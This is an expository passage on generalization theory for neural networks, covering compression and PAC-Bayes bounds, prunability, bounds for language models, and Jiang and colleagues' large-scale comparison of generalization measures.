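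The theorem applies to the compressed network, so it gives no guarantee for the original if compression changes the network's predictions.

### Compression through noise stability

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, argued that trained networks are compressible because they damp noise. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer in a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had 10% of the input's norm, and its relative effect shrank rapidly in later layers. A crude approximation of a layer should therefore do little harm if its errors resemble random noise.

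One compression method fixes k random matrices with entries of +1 and −1 before training. For each weight matrix A, it stores only k numbers, the inner products of A with the random matrices. Multiplying each random matrix by its number and averaging the results gives an approximation of A. A smaller k makes the approximation noisier, so a network that tolerates more noise can be stored with fewer numbers.

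Suppose a network is compressed to q parameters with r possible values each, and its scores on the n training examples change so little that every example with a margin above γ is still classified correctly. The compressed network's error on new data is then at most the share of training examples on which the original network's margin is γ or less, plus a constant times √(q·ln r/n).

Arora and colleagues measure a layer's tolerance to noise by comparing how much the layer amplifies noise with how much it amplifies its actual input. For a matrix W and an input x, the noise sensitivity is ‖W‖_F²·‖x‖²/‖Wx‖². For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), it is 50 × 2/90, or about 1.1, at x = (1, 1), the direction that the matrix stretches most, and 50 × 2/10 = 10 at x = (1, −1). Training that aligns a layer with its inputs therefore lowers its noise sensitivity and makes it easier to compress.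 The spectral-norm bounds instead use the worst case, in which every later layer magnifies an error as much as possible.

The table gives the theory's effective parameter count for some layers of the VGG-19 network, leaving out constants, logarithms and the depth factor.

| Layer | Actual weights | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 |
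| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 |

The later layers, which hold most of the weights, have effective parameter counts that are a few percent of their actual counts or less, but the effective counts for layers 4 and 6 are several times the actual ones. The seven layers total about 4.2 million effective parameters for 50,000 training images, so the bound is vacuous. It is still much tighter than the norm bounds, the best of which is about 10^15 on the same network, far above even a count based on VC dimension.

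The new quantity also moved in the right direction in two tests. Late in training, when the training error was almost zero, it kept falling along with the test error, though by less. The layers of an AlexNet trained on true labels were also less sensitive to noise than those of one trained on shuffled labels.

The guarantee covers only the compressed network. Arora and colleagues suggest that showing the noise properties hold for all inputs, not just the training set, could extend it to the original network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later provided a general framework that extends these bounds to the uncompressed network.

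### Pruning, rounding and encoding

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) compressed trained networks with methods that engineers had used for years to fit networks on phones and other small devices. They then used the compressed sizes in a generalization bound.

1. Pruning sets most of the weights to zero.
2. Quantization replaces each remaining weight with the nearest value in a short list, called a codebook.
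3. Encoding stores the codebook, the positions of the remaining weights, and the codebook entry for each one.

A compressed version of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, trained on MNIST keeps 1.5% of the original 431,000 weights and uses 4 bits for each. The 4-bit codes take up only about 3.2 KiB of the compressed network's 8.1 KiB, and most of the rest records the positions of the remaining weights.

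The bound uses an even smaller size, because the network tolerates noise in its weights, so they can be described less precisely. Zhou and colleagues formalize this with a PAC-Bayes bound for a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the remaining weights. The noise reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB, and the error bound was 46%. For that size and 60,000 digits, the formula for networks without training errors gives nearly the same bound, 45%.

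A useful bound was harder to get for ImageNet. AlexNet and VGG-16, with 61 and 128 million weights, were too large, so Zhou and colleagues chose MobileNet, a network designed for phones, and pruned 67% of its weights. The compressed network had an effective size of 350 KiB and classified 65% of the training images correctly. The square-root formula would limit its error to 35% + 91% = 126%, but a PAC-Bayes bound that is tighter for long descriptions gave 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among 1,000 classes. This was the first nonvacuous bound for ImageNet. The pruned network's error on held-out images was about 40%.

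Zhou and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that a training method which overfits on average must produce networks that need many bits to describe. They then pruned 56-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. Removing half the weights barely reduced any network's training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. Differences appeared only with heavier pruning, which reduced training accuracy faster in networks trained on more random labels. Having many unnecessary weights is therefore not by itself a sign that a network generalizes.

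### Training in a small subspace

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made networks compressible from the start. They write the full vector of weights as

θ = θ₀ + P·w,

where θ₀ is the random initialization, P is a fixed random matrix, and w is a short vector with d entries. Training changes only w. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so the description needs little besides w. Lotfi and colleagues round each entry of w to one of a few levels, which they also learn, and give common levels shorter codewords.

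For MNIST, the description has 1,000 entries, each set to one of seven levels. Each entry takes at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, and the whole description takes 0.38 KB. The table compares this method's error bounds with those from pruning. In the last column, θ₀ is a network trained on another dataset, so the description only needs to record the changes made for the new task.

| Dataset | Pruning | Subspace | Subspace, pretrained |
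|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.6% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | not applicable |

Training θ₀ on part of the dataset and computing the bound on the rest gives much lower figures, such as 16.6% for CIFAR-10. But Lotfi and colleagues found that the best choice of d was then zero, so the subspace contributed nothing and the bound was an ordinary test on held-out data. They conclude that such bounds don't help explain how the network learned, and base their explanations on the weaker bounds in the table.

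These bounds changed in sensible ways with the data and the architecture. A convolutional network had a better bound on CIFAR-10 than a fully connected one with the same number of weights, 500,000. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the images, which destroys the local patterns that convolution uses, the convolutional network became harder to compress and lost its advantage. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100%. On rotated digits, a network with built-in rotational symmetry compressed better than an ordinary one of equal size.

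The bounds also barely changed when training used the whole dataset at every step instead of small random batches. They went from 11.6% to 11.2% on MNIST, and from 74.7% to 75.3% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Lotfi and colleagues infer that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent isn't necessary for generalization.

As Lotfi and colleagues widened a convolutional network, they could compress it by a larger factor, but its compressed size still grew, though slowly. The best bound came from a network with slightly more weights than training examples, although wider networks tend to generalize better.

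Zhang and Louis dispute that these bounds explain generalization. They split the bound into the compressed network's training error and a term for that network's size, then varied the number of training examples. Modern networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, but the compressed network's training error was large and grew with the training set until it tracked the test error. Most of the bound therefore came from mistakes that compression introduced. The size term stayed almost flat on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it didn't reflect how learning changes with more data.

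The flat size term seems the less serious finding, because the code length can hardly change when the subspace dimension and number of levels are fixed. The full method selects the dimension for each dataset (1,000 for MNIST, 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100), so size does increase with difficulty. The large training error is harder to dismiss, because the theorem bounds the error of the compressed network, which fits its data poorly, rather than that of the uncompressed network, which fits them well and is the one that needs explaining. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether the compressed network can be used to bound the error of the uncompressed one.

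### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. The bounds require a loss with an upper limit, which this one lacks. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) limits the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over all tokens, which gets a small weight α. With 50,000 possible tokens and α = 0.1, the loss on any token is at most log₂ 500,000, or about 19 bits.

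The bounds also require independent examples, but the tokens in a text depend on one another, so the 2023 bounds treat each document as one example. There are far fewer documents than weights, so the compressed model has to be extremely small. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, in a random subspace of low-rank changes to its initial weights. The bound on the loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing.

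That is roughly the difference between choosing among 4,500 equally likely tokens and choosing among 50,000. But compression made the model much worse. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for GPT-2 trained normally, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The bound for the normally trained model was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous. As with the image networks, the compressed model's own loss makes up most of the nonvacuous bound.

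Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 849 million weights, had better bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 bits. Lotfi and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models learn simpler representations of the data. But the differences are small, and the bounds on the share of wrongly predicted tokens range from 96.0% to 96.7% with no clear trend.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead of documents. Its theorem uses a martingale inequality, which allows each token to depend on the ones before it. Counting tokens raises n to 9 billion for one collection of web text and to 1.2 trillion for the Amber dataset. With so many examples, rounding the weights of an ordinary pretrained model is enough compression. The next table gives bounds for GPT-2 on the web text and for Meta's LLaMA2 models, rounded to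 2 bits per weight, on Amber.

| Model | Weights | Bound, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These figures are much lower, but they bound a different quantity. The theorem keeps every context in the training text fixed, redraws only the next token, and bounds the average loss on the redrawn tokens. It does not cover new contexts, such as those in users' prompts.

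Lotfi and colleagues reply that a model can't do well on redrawn tokens by memorizing the originals, because many different tokens can follow most contexts, especially at the start of a sentence. They estimated how well GPT-2 models of several sizes do on redrawn tokens, using LLaMA2-7B to draw them. The absolute correlation between these estimates and the models' average accuracy on other language tasks was 97.9%.

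That supports the choice of quantity more than the bound. The estimated loss falls as GPT-2 grows, but the bound on it gets worse in both families of models, because the size term grows faster than the loss falls. As a complexity measure, the bound would therefore rank these models in the wrong order. For example, 70 billion weights at 2 bits each take up 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square-root term is 0.20, which the theorem multiplies by the range of the loss. For 7 billion weights, the term is 0.06.

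Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, argue that the comparison should let the data grow with the model. The most efficient use of a computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, so the number of weights per token stays at 1/20 as models grow. At b bits per weight, the description then takes b/20 bits per token at any scale. In natural logarithms, this gives a complexity of

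C = b·ln 2/20,

plus a negligible term. For b = 3, C is about 0.1.

Their theorem limits the same redrawn-token loss, for a model that they have both rounded and mixed with uniform guessing. It also improves the dependence on C. The 2024 bound grows with √(C/2), which is about 0.23 here, while the main term of the new one grows with C itself. The cost of mixing in uniform guessing still grows with √C, as does a small term that shrinks when the model's loss varies little from token to token. For a typical large model with 50,000 possible tokens, Finzi and colleagues estimate four contributions to the limit on the gap, in nats (units of 1.44 bits):

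| Source | Formula | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the description | C·ln V | 1.2 |
| Mixing with uniform guessing | √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Rounding the weights | measured increase in loss | 0.1 |
| Variation of the loss | Σ·√C | 0.03 |

Here V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures the variation. Adding the total of about 1.8 nats to the training loss of around 2 nats gives a bound on the loss of about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing. The 1.8-nat limit is still loose, because in practice the gap is extremely small when a model sees each text only about once.

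Finzi and colleagues conclude that the bound improves with scale, since larger models lose less from rounding and their losses vary less. But at 3 bits per weight, those two terms make up only 0.13 of the 1.8 nats, and the rest doesn't depend on scale. The bound can improve substantially only if larger models need fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues argue separately that they do, because the information a model takes in from its data grows more slowly than its number of weights.

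### Prunability

Kuhn and colleagues used pruning to predict which networks generalize better, without trying to guarantee a low error. In their ResNets of increasing width, the number of weights left after pruning rose while the test error fell, so this number ranks the networks wrongly, just as the raw parameter count does. The fraction of weights left fell with width. They call this fraction prunability, so a low value means that a network survives heavy pruning. Let ρ be the fraction kept. The procedure for finding it is:

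1. Compute the trained network's cross-entropy loss on the training data.
2. Set the smallest 98% of the weights to zero all at once, with no retraining, so that ρ = 0.02.
3. If the training loss is now at most 10% above its original value, stop and report ρ.
4. Otherwise, return to the trained network, keep a slightly larger fraction, and repeat step 3.

The 10% tolerance is relative, so a training loss of 0.01 may rise only to 0.011, while a loss of 0.5 may rise to 0.55. Kuhn and colleagues report that the choice of tolerance made little difference.

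The motivation comes from a PAC-Bayes bound for dropout, a training method that temporarily deletes random parts of the network. Suppose a randomized classifier keeps each weight with probability ρ and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the weights it keeps. If the prior does the same with all weights centred at zero, the divergence between the two is ρ‖w‖²/2. The limit on the gap is then

√((ρ‖w‖²/2 + ln(n/δ) + ln c) / (2(n − 1))),

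where c is the number of values of ρ that the search considers. With 50,000 examples, ‖w‖² = 10,000 and c = 50, lowering ρ from 1 to 0.2 cuts the limit from 22 percentage points to 10.

The bound motivates prunability only loosely. It covers random pruning with added noise, whereas prunability is measured by removing the smallest weights without adding noise. The measure also omits the squared norm, which the bound multiplies by ρ. Kuhn and colleagues expect the bound to be vacuous for many large networks and present the experiments as their main contribution.

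Kuhn and colleagues trained 324 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, extending the pool that Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues built to study margins. The networks had three widths, three depths, three dropout rates and three strengths of weight decay, with and without data augmentation, and each combination was trained twice. The table gives Kendall's tau between each measure and the generalization gap, first over the whole pool and then for networks that differ only in width, dropout or depth. Psi is the average of the single-hyperparameter scores for all five hyperparameters.

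| Measure | Overall | Width | Dropout | Depth | Psi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prunability | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Prunability, random pruning | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Weights left after pruning | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.70 | −0.38 | 0.05 |
| Parameter count | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.10 |
| Frobenius norms | −0.61 | −0.08 | −0.80 | 0.46 | −0.11 |
| Sharpness under random noise | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
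| Training speed | 0.71 | −0.06 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Margins at several layers | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

The Frobenius measure is the depth-normalized product. Training speed is the negative of the sum of the training losses over all epochs (passes through the data). The margin measure is the regression on margin statistics by Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues.

Prunability has the highest score for width, the hyperparameter it was designed to handle, though 0.16 is still low. Overall, it beats the norm and sharpness measures but not training speed or margins. Most of its success comes from dropout. Its scores for weight decay and data augmentation are −0.001 and 0.01. Its average over the four hyperparameters other than dropout is 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 for sharpness.

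A high score is less surprising for dropout than for the other hyperparameters. Dropout trains a network to work with parts missing, so a network trained with more dropout should tolerate pruning better, whatever its generalization gap. Because dropout also reduces that gap, prunability and generalization could be correlated without any direct link between them.

Kuhn and colleagues used conditional mutual information to check for a direct causal connection between prunability and the generalization gap. It measures how much knowing the order of two networks on one quantity helps predict their order on another, once some of the hyperparameters are known. The normalized score was 0.03 for prunability and 0.18 for margins, and they accept that a direct causal connection looks somewhat less likely for prunability.

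A separate test used convolutional networks of 32 widths, trained on CIFAR-100, whose test loss showed double descent. Prunability also rose and fell with width, and its tau with test loss was 0.36. No other measure exceeded 0.14, and effective dimensionality, which Maddox and colleagues had proposed for this setting, had a tau of −0.02. For test error, however, prunability had a tau of 0.13 and a simpler margin measure had 0.43. Margins also did better than prunability in a second double descent experiment, which used ResNets.

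### Pruning and flatness

Setting a weight to zero is one way of perturbing it, so prunability might just be a measure of flatness. The sharpness measure in the table uses the same tolerance, since it depends on the amount of random noise needed to raise the training loss by 10%. Of the measures that Kuhn and colleagues compared with prunability, this one had the highest conditional mutual information with it, at 0.045, compared with 0.012 for margins and 0.001 for training speed.

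To separate the two, they pruned networks trained on CIFAR-100 and compared the result with the result of moving the same weights the same total distance in a random direction. Pruning generally raised the training loss more than the random change did. But in a ResNet, some pruning lowered the test loss, which random changes never did. In a smaller convolutional network, pruning did not lower the test loss, but moderate pruning raised it less than random changes did.

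So pruning has a different effect from random noise, and Kuhn and colleagues suggest that this explains prunability's higher correlations. This explanation fits the overall tau of 0.65 against 0.43, but it fits less well with the scores for hyperparameters other than dropout, where prunability had no advantage on average.

The improvement in test loss also makes it harder to use compression to explain generalization. Researchers have known since at least 1991 that pruning often makes networks generalize better, so it can act as a regularizer as well as a way to measure complexity. A pruned network may therefore have a smaller generalization gap than the original, and a bound on its error may partly reflect the effect of pruning.

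## The comparison of 40 measures on thousands of image classifiers

Many of the experiments described so far tested a few measures on a small pool of networks, often varying only the width or the share of random labels. In a broader test published at ICLR 2020, Jiang and colleagues trained over two thousand convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying seven hyperparameters, and scored 40 measures on how well they ranked the networks by generalization gap. They repeated the experiment five times and ran it once on SVHN, bringing the total to more than 10,000 networks.

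Jiang and colleagues also considered testing a measure by adding it to the training loss as a penalty and seeing whether the networks generalize better. A negative result would be hard to interpret. The penalty might make training harder, or ordinary training might already keep the measure low, so that a penalty would change little even if low values were the reason networks generalize. Researchers can't run a control for the second possibility because they can't switch off this tendency of ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues therefore relied on correlations and tried to design a pool of networks in which correlations would mislead as little as possible.

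### The pool of networks

All the networks follow Network-in-Network, a compact convolutional design from 2013. Each is a stack of blocks, and a block has one layer of 3×3 filters followed by two layers of 1×1 filters. A final layer turns the channels into ten class scores and averages them over the image. The seven hyperparameters took these values:

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks |
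| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels |
| Dropout | 0, 0.25 or 0.5 |
| Batch size | 32, 64 or 128 |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum, Adam or RMSProp |
| Learning rate | 0.1, 0.032 or 0.01 for SGD; 0.001, 0.00032 or 0.0001 for the others |
| Weight decay | 0, 0.0001 or 0.0005 (0.0003 for RMSProp) |

Adam and RMSProp are versions of gradient descent that adapt the step size for each weight separately, so they have their own learning rates. All combinations make 3^7 = 2,187 networks.

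Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss on the training images reached 0.01, which corresponds to a typical probability of 99% for the correct class. Jiang and colleagues discarded the networks that never reached this loss, fewer than 5% of the total. If training had stopped after a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fit the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted the generalization gap. The stopping rule used the loss instead of the training error because the error fluctuates more and can't distinguish networks once it reaches zero.

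Checking the loss on all 50,000 images at every step would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated it from 100 random batches, and the final losses varied slightly around 0.01. This variation still correlated with the generalization gap, with a Kendall's tau of 0.149, slightly higher than that of the inverse of the margin.

Jiang and colleagues left out data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Networks trained with it often couldn't reach the target loss of 0.01, and they also tend to generalize better. Any measure that reflected the training loss could therefore have seemed to predict the generalization gap only because it differed between networks trained with and without augmentation. They kept batch normalization because the networks couldn't reliably reach the target loss without it, and they folded it into the weights before computing any measure.

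### Kendall's tau and Psi

Kendall's tau compares every pair of networks. A pair scores 1 if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap, −1 if it has the smaller gap, and 0 if the two are tied. Tau is the average score. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.4 means the measure orders 70% of pairs correctly.

A measure can get a high tau by detecting a single hyperparameter. Take four invented networks with these generalization gaps:

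| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 20% | 16% |
| Deep | 12% | 8% |

Suppose a measure equals 2 for both shallow networks and 1 for both deep ones, whatever their learning rates. Four of the six pairs contain a shallow and a deep network, and the measure orders all four correctly, while the other two pairs are ties. Tau is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, which is fairly high even though the measure depends only on depth.

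The granulated Kendall score, Psi, compares only networks that differ in exactly one hyperparameter. In the example, the two networks with a low learning rate differ only in depth, and so do the two with a high learning rate. The measure orders both pairs correctly, so its score for depth is 1. Its score for learning rate is 0, because the measure gives the same value to networks of equal depth. Psi is the average of the two scores, 0.5.

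For each of the seven hyperparameters, the full experiment has 729 groups of three networks that differ only in that hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues compute tau within each group and average the results to get a measure's score for that hyperparameter. Psi is the average of the seven scores, so a measure that detects the effect of only one hyperparameter can't have a Psi much above 1/7, or 0.14.

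In this comparison, a measure based only on depth would have a tau of 0.362 but a Psi of 0.11. Tau was even more misleading on SVHN, where depth had a stronger effect. Depth alone reached a tau of 0.62 there, higher than the 0.57 of the sharpness measure that did best on CIFAR-10. Researchers still use Psi for this reason. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) avoids a single correlation over all networks because large changes in architecture or other hyperparameters can dominate it.

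Psi compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, so it doesn't test a measure on pairs in which two or more change together. With all 2,187 networks, it would use only about 15,000 of the 2.4 million possible pairs. The Fisher–Rao norm, for example, had a Psi of 0.154 but a tau of only 0.078. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the norm can capture the effect of changing one hyperparameter but not the interactions between hyperparameters.

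### Two baselines

To show what scores are realistic, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by a "noisy oracle", the measured generalization gap plus random noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the oracle had a tau of 0.714 and a Psi of 0.487. At 5 points, the scores fell to 0.438 and 0.256. Psi is lower than tau because networks that differ in one hyperparameter often have similar gaps, so the noise reverses their order more often.

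A small test set produces similar noise. For a network with a true error of 15%, the error measured on 320 held-out images has a standard deviation of 2 points. It is 5 points on 50 images and 0.36 points on the full 10,000 test images. So the two oracles are roughly equivalent to testing each network on a few hundred images and a few dozen images, respectively.

The other baseline ranks networks by a single hyperparameter, following practitioners' usual expectations. For example, it predicts that networks with more dropout have a smaller generalization gap, which gives a score of 0.969 on the dropout comparisons. The corresponding scores are 0.909 for greater depth, 0.735 for stronger weight decay and 0.733 for a higher learning rate, but only 0.171 for greater width and −0.055 for the expected order of the optimizers.

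The low score for width matters because several theories behind norm measures were meant to explain why wider networks generalize better. In this pool, width changed the gap too little to test them well. Even the oracle with 2 points of noise scored 0.360 on width, compared with 0.717 on depth. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues criticize the comparison in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) for keeping pairs whose gaps differ by less than the measurement noise. When they filtered out such pairs in their own similar experiment, only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained.

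### The scores

The table gives the main families' scores on CIFAR-10, along with their scores for the two hyperparameters that affected the gap most reliably.

| Measure | Depth | Dropout | Psi | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.909 | 0.000 | −0.154 | −0.175 |
| Spectral measure, from the origin | −0.908 | −0.762 | −0.434 | −0.537 |
| Distance from initialization | 0.526 | −0.833 | −0.341 | −0.263 |
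| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.270 | 0.311 | 0.373 |
| Depth-normalized Frobenius product | 0.913 | −0.199 | 0.378 | 0.418 |
| Inverse margin | 0.758 | −0.593 | 0.121 | 0.124 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.516 | 0.484 |
| Oracle, 2 points of noise | 0.717 | 0.657 | 0.487 | 0.714 |
| Oracle, 5 points of noise | 0.384 | 0.375 | 0.256 | 0.438 |

These differences are not due to random seeds. Over the five runs, the standard deviation of Psi was about 0.005 for most measures.

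Deeper and wider networks have more weights but, in this pool, usually smaller generalization gaps, so the parameter count scores −0.909 on depth and −0.171 on width. The other five hyperparameters don't change the count, so they contribute zero to Psi, the average over all seven, which is −0.154. The VC measure has the same Psi.

The spectral measure is a version of the spectrally normalized margin bound for convolutional networks. It had the wrong sign for every hyperparameter and put only about 23% of pairs in the right order. Jiang and colleagues removed the constants and extra terms in the bound to check whether they caused this, but the scores did not change. Measuring the weights from their initial values instead of from zero made the result slightly worse, with a Psi of −0.508.

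Magnitude-aware sharpness lets each weight move by up to a fixed fraction of its own size. Jiang and colleagues searched for the largest fraction at which no such change raises the training error above 10%, and the measure is the inverse square of that fraction. Its correlation with the generalization gap was positive for all seven hyperparameters, and its Psi was higher than that of the oracle with 2 points of noise. It therefore ranks networks that differ in a single hyperparameter about as well as a test on a few hundred images. It is much weaker at ranking the whole pool, where it does only a little better than the oracle with 5 points of noise.

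This sharpness measure lost its advantage when it was turned into a generalization bound, with psi falling from 0.516 to −0.059. The bound adds one term for every weight in the network, and its scores for depth and width are identical to those of the parameter count. In these comparisons, the number of terms evidently outweighs any difference in sharpness, so the bound ranks networks by size instead of flatness.

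### How depth normalization changes the result

The product of squared spectral norms scored −0.909 on depth, while its depth-normalized form, d times the d-th root of the product for a network with d layers, scored +0.909. The sign can flip because normalizing can reverse the order of two networks. Suppose that a two-layer network has a product of 100, and that a four-layer network with a smaller generalization gap has a product of 256. The product is higher for the deeper network even though its gap is smaller. The normalized values are 2 × √100 = 20 and 4 × 256^(1/4) = 16, which match the order of the gaps.

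The normalized value is the number of layers times a typical squared norm per layer. It falls with depth only if the typical squared norm shrinks by a larger factor than the number of layers grows. In the example, the number of layers doubles while the typical squared norm drops from 10 to 4.

Networks of equal depth rank in the same order under both formulas, so the scores for the other six hyperparameters don't change. Normalization still raised Psi from −0.482 to −0.223 and tau from −0.559 to 0.102. For the product of Frobenius norms, it raised Psi from 0.117 to 0.378 and tau from −0.297 to 0.418. The only input it adds is the depth, which is known from the architecture.

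The success of the Frobenius measure is therefore poor evidence for the theorems behind it. Those bounds contain the unnormalized product, whose correlation with generalization had the wrong sign when depth varied. Jiang and colleagues introduced the normalized form to correct for depth, so its success doesn't support the theorems either.

The two products also differ on hyperparameters other than depth. Averaged over those six, the Frobenius product scores 0.29 and the spectral product −0.41. Their scores differ most for learning rate, at 0.538 and −0.722. Higher learning rates usually reduced the gap, so these signs imply that such rates also tended to lower the Frobenius norms and raise the spectral norms. When a layer's Frobenius norm falls while its spectral norm rises, its effect becomes concentrated in fewer directions.

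The sum of the layers' Frobenius-to-spectral ratios measures this concentration. It scored 0.744 on learning rate, 0.665 on weight decay, 0.563 on batch size and 0.351 on dropout. Its average over the six hyperparameters other than depth is 0.43, close to the 0.46 of the best sharpness measure. But it scored −0.898 on depth, since a sum over layers tends to grow as layers are added, and this reduced its Psi to 0.243 and its tau to −0.008. The spectral bound multiplies this sum by the product of spectral norms, which evidently dominates the bound.

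The Fisher–Rao norm may have a similar problem. Its formula includes the factor (d + 1)², which rises with depth while the gap falls, and it scored −0.553 on depth. The path norm scored 0.934 on depth and was positive for all seven hyperparameters. Its tau of 0.373 is hardly higher than the 0.362 for depth alone, but its Psi is 0.311 and its average score on the other six hyperparameters is 0.21, so it responds to more than depth.

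### Why dropout raises the norms

Networks trained with more dropout nearly always had a smaller gap, but they also tended to have larger norms. The dropout score was −0.833 for distance from initialization, −0.762 for the spectral measure and −0.516 for the sum of squared weights. Jiang and colleagues call this unexpected, because larger norms should mean more capacity and overfitting.

Longer training is a likely explanation. The number of steps needed to reach a loss of 0.1 had a dropout score of −0.861, so networks with more dropout usually trained for longer and ended up with smaller gaps. All the networks had to reach the same final loss, so the weights had more time to move in those that dropout slowed down. The stopping rule, which prevents the training loss from revealing the gap, may therefore have helped give the norms the wrong sign.

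Other hyperparameters show a similar pattern. For weight decay, the number of steps scored −0.628 and the distance from initialization −0.669. For batch size, the scores were −0.664 and −0.317. Weight decay might also affect the distance more directly, since it pulls the weights toward zero and so usually away from their initial values. Jiang and colleagues checked this by looking only at networks trained without weight decay, and the distance still correlated negatively with the generalization gap.

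These results are evidence against a general rule that solutions closer to initialization generalize better. Nagarajan and Kolter had found that the distance from initialization stayed constant or fell as networks widened. Here the score for width was −0.166, but width had little effect on the gap, so this only weakly contradicts their finding. The large negative scores were for dropout, learning rate and weight decay, which the earlier experiments on width did not test.

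Dropout also reduced the margins, according to the main results table, where the inverse margin scored −0.593 on dropout but 0.758 on depth. Dividing the norms by the squared margin, as the bounds require, made little difference, changing Psi from −0.482 to −0.456 for the spectral product and from 0.117 to 0.130 for the Frobenius product. One probable reason is that the networks had the same final loss, which had already made their outputs similar in scale.

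### The conditional mutual information test

If a hyperparameter affects a measure and the generalization gap separately, as dropout may do with prunability, lowering the measure by some other means would not reduce the gap. To check for a direct link, Jiang and colleagues used conditional mutual information, which Kuhn and colleagues later computed for prunability. The test is based on Verma and Pearl's 1991 Inductive Causation algorithm, which infers possible causal links from statistical independence.

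1. For each pair of networks, record which one has the higher value of the measure and which one has the larger gap.
2. Calculate how much the first fact reduces the uncertainty about the second. The result, the normalized mutual information, is 0 if the measure is useless and 1 if it settles the order of the gaps.
3. Repeat the calculation with the values of one or two hyperparameters already known for both networks, so that only the information the measure adds to them counts.
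4. Do this for every choice of one or two hyperparameters, and take the lowest result as the measure's final score.

The parameter count gets a final score of zero. Depth and width determine it completely, so it adds no information once they are known. The next table shows how the information shrinks for other measures.

| Measure | No hyperparameters known | Depth known | Lowest with two known |
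|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.174 | 0.142 | 0.054 |
| Spectral measure, from initialization | 0.254 | 0.118 | 0.056 |
| Spectral measure, from the origin | 0.219 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Path norm | 0.103 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Depth-normalized Frobenius product | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.012 |
| Distance from initialization | 0.050 | 0.156 | 0.013 |
| Oracle, 5 points of noise | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.050 |

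The spectral measures can have high mutual information because it doesn't depend on whether a measure's ranking is correct or reversed. The version measured from the origin orders 77% of pairs wrongly, but reversing its ranking would put those pairs in the right order, so it is more informative than the sharpness measure, which orders 74% correctly. Much of this information comes from depth. Once the depths are known, the spectral measure's mutual information drops from 0.219 to 0.081, while the sharpness measure's drops by only about a fifth.

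Distance from initialization carries more information about generalization when depth is known. It ranks networks correctly when they differ in depth but wrongly when they differ in most other hyperparameters, so the positive and negative relationships partly cancel across the whole pool. Fixing the depths removes the positive relationship and leaves a more consistent negative one.

Jiang and colleagues report that magnitude-aware sharpness has the highest mutual information overall. It does among the sharpness measures, but in their full results the spectral measure from initialization has a slightly higher final score. That spectral measure is wrong-signed on Psi, but reversing it would give 0.508, close to the 0.516 for magnitude-aware sharpness. Reversing a sharpness bound measured from initialization, which is also wrong-signed, would give 0.541, the highest of all.

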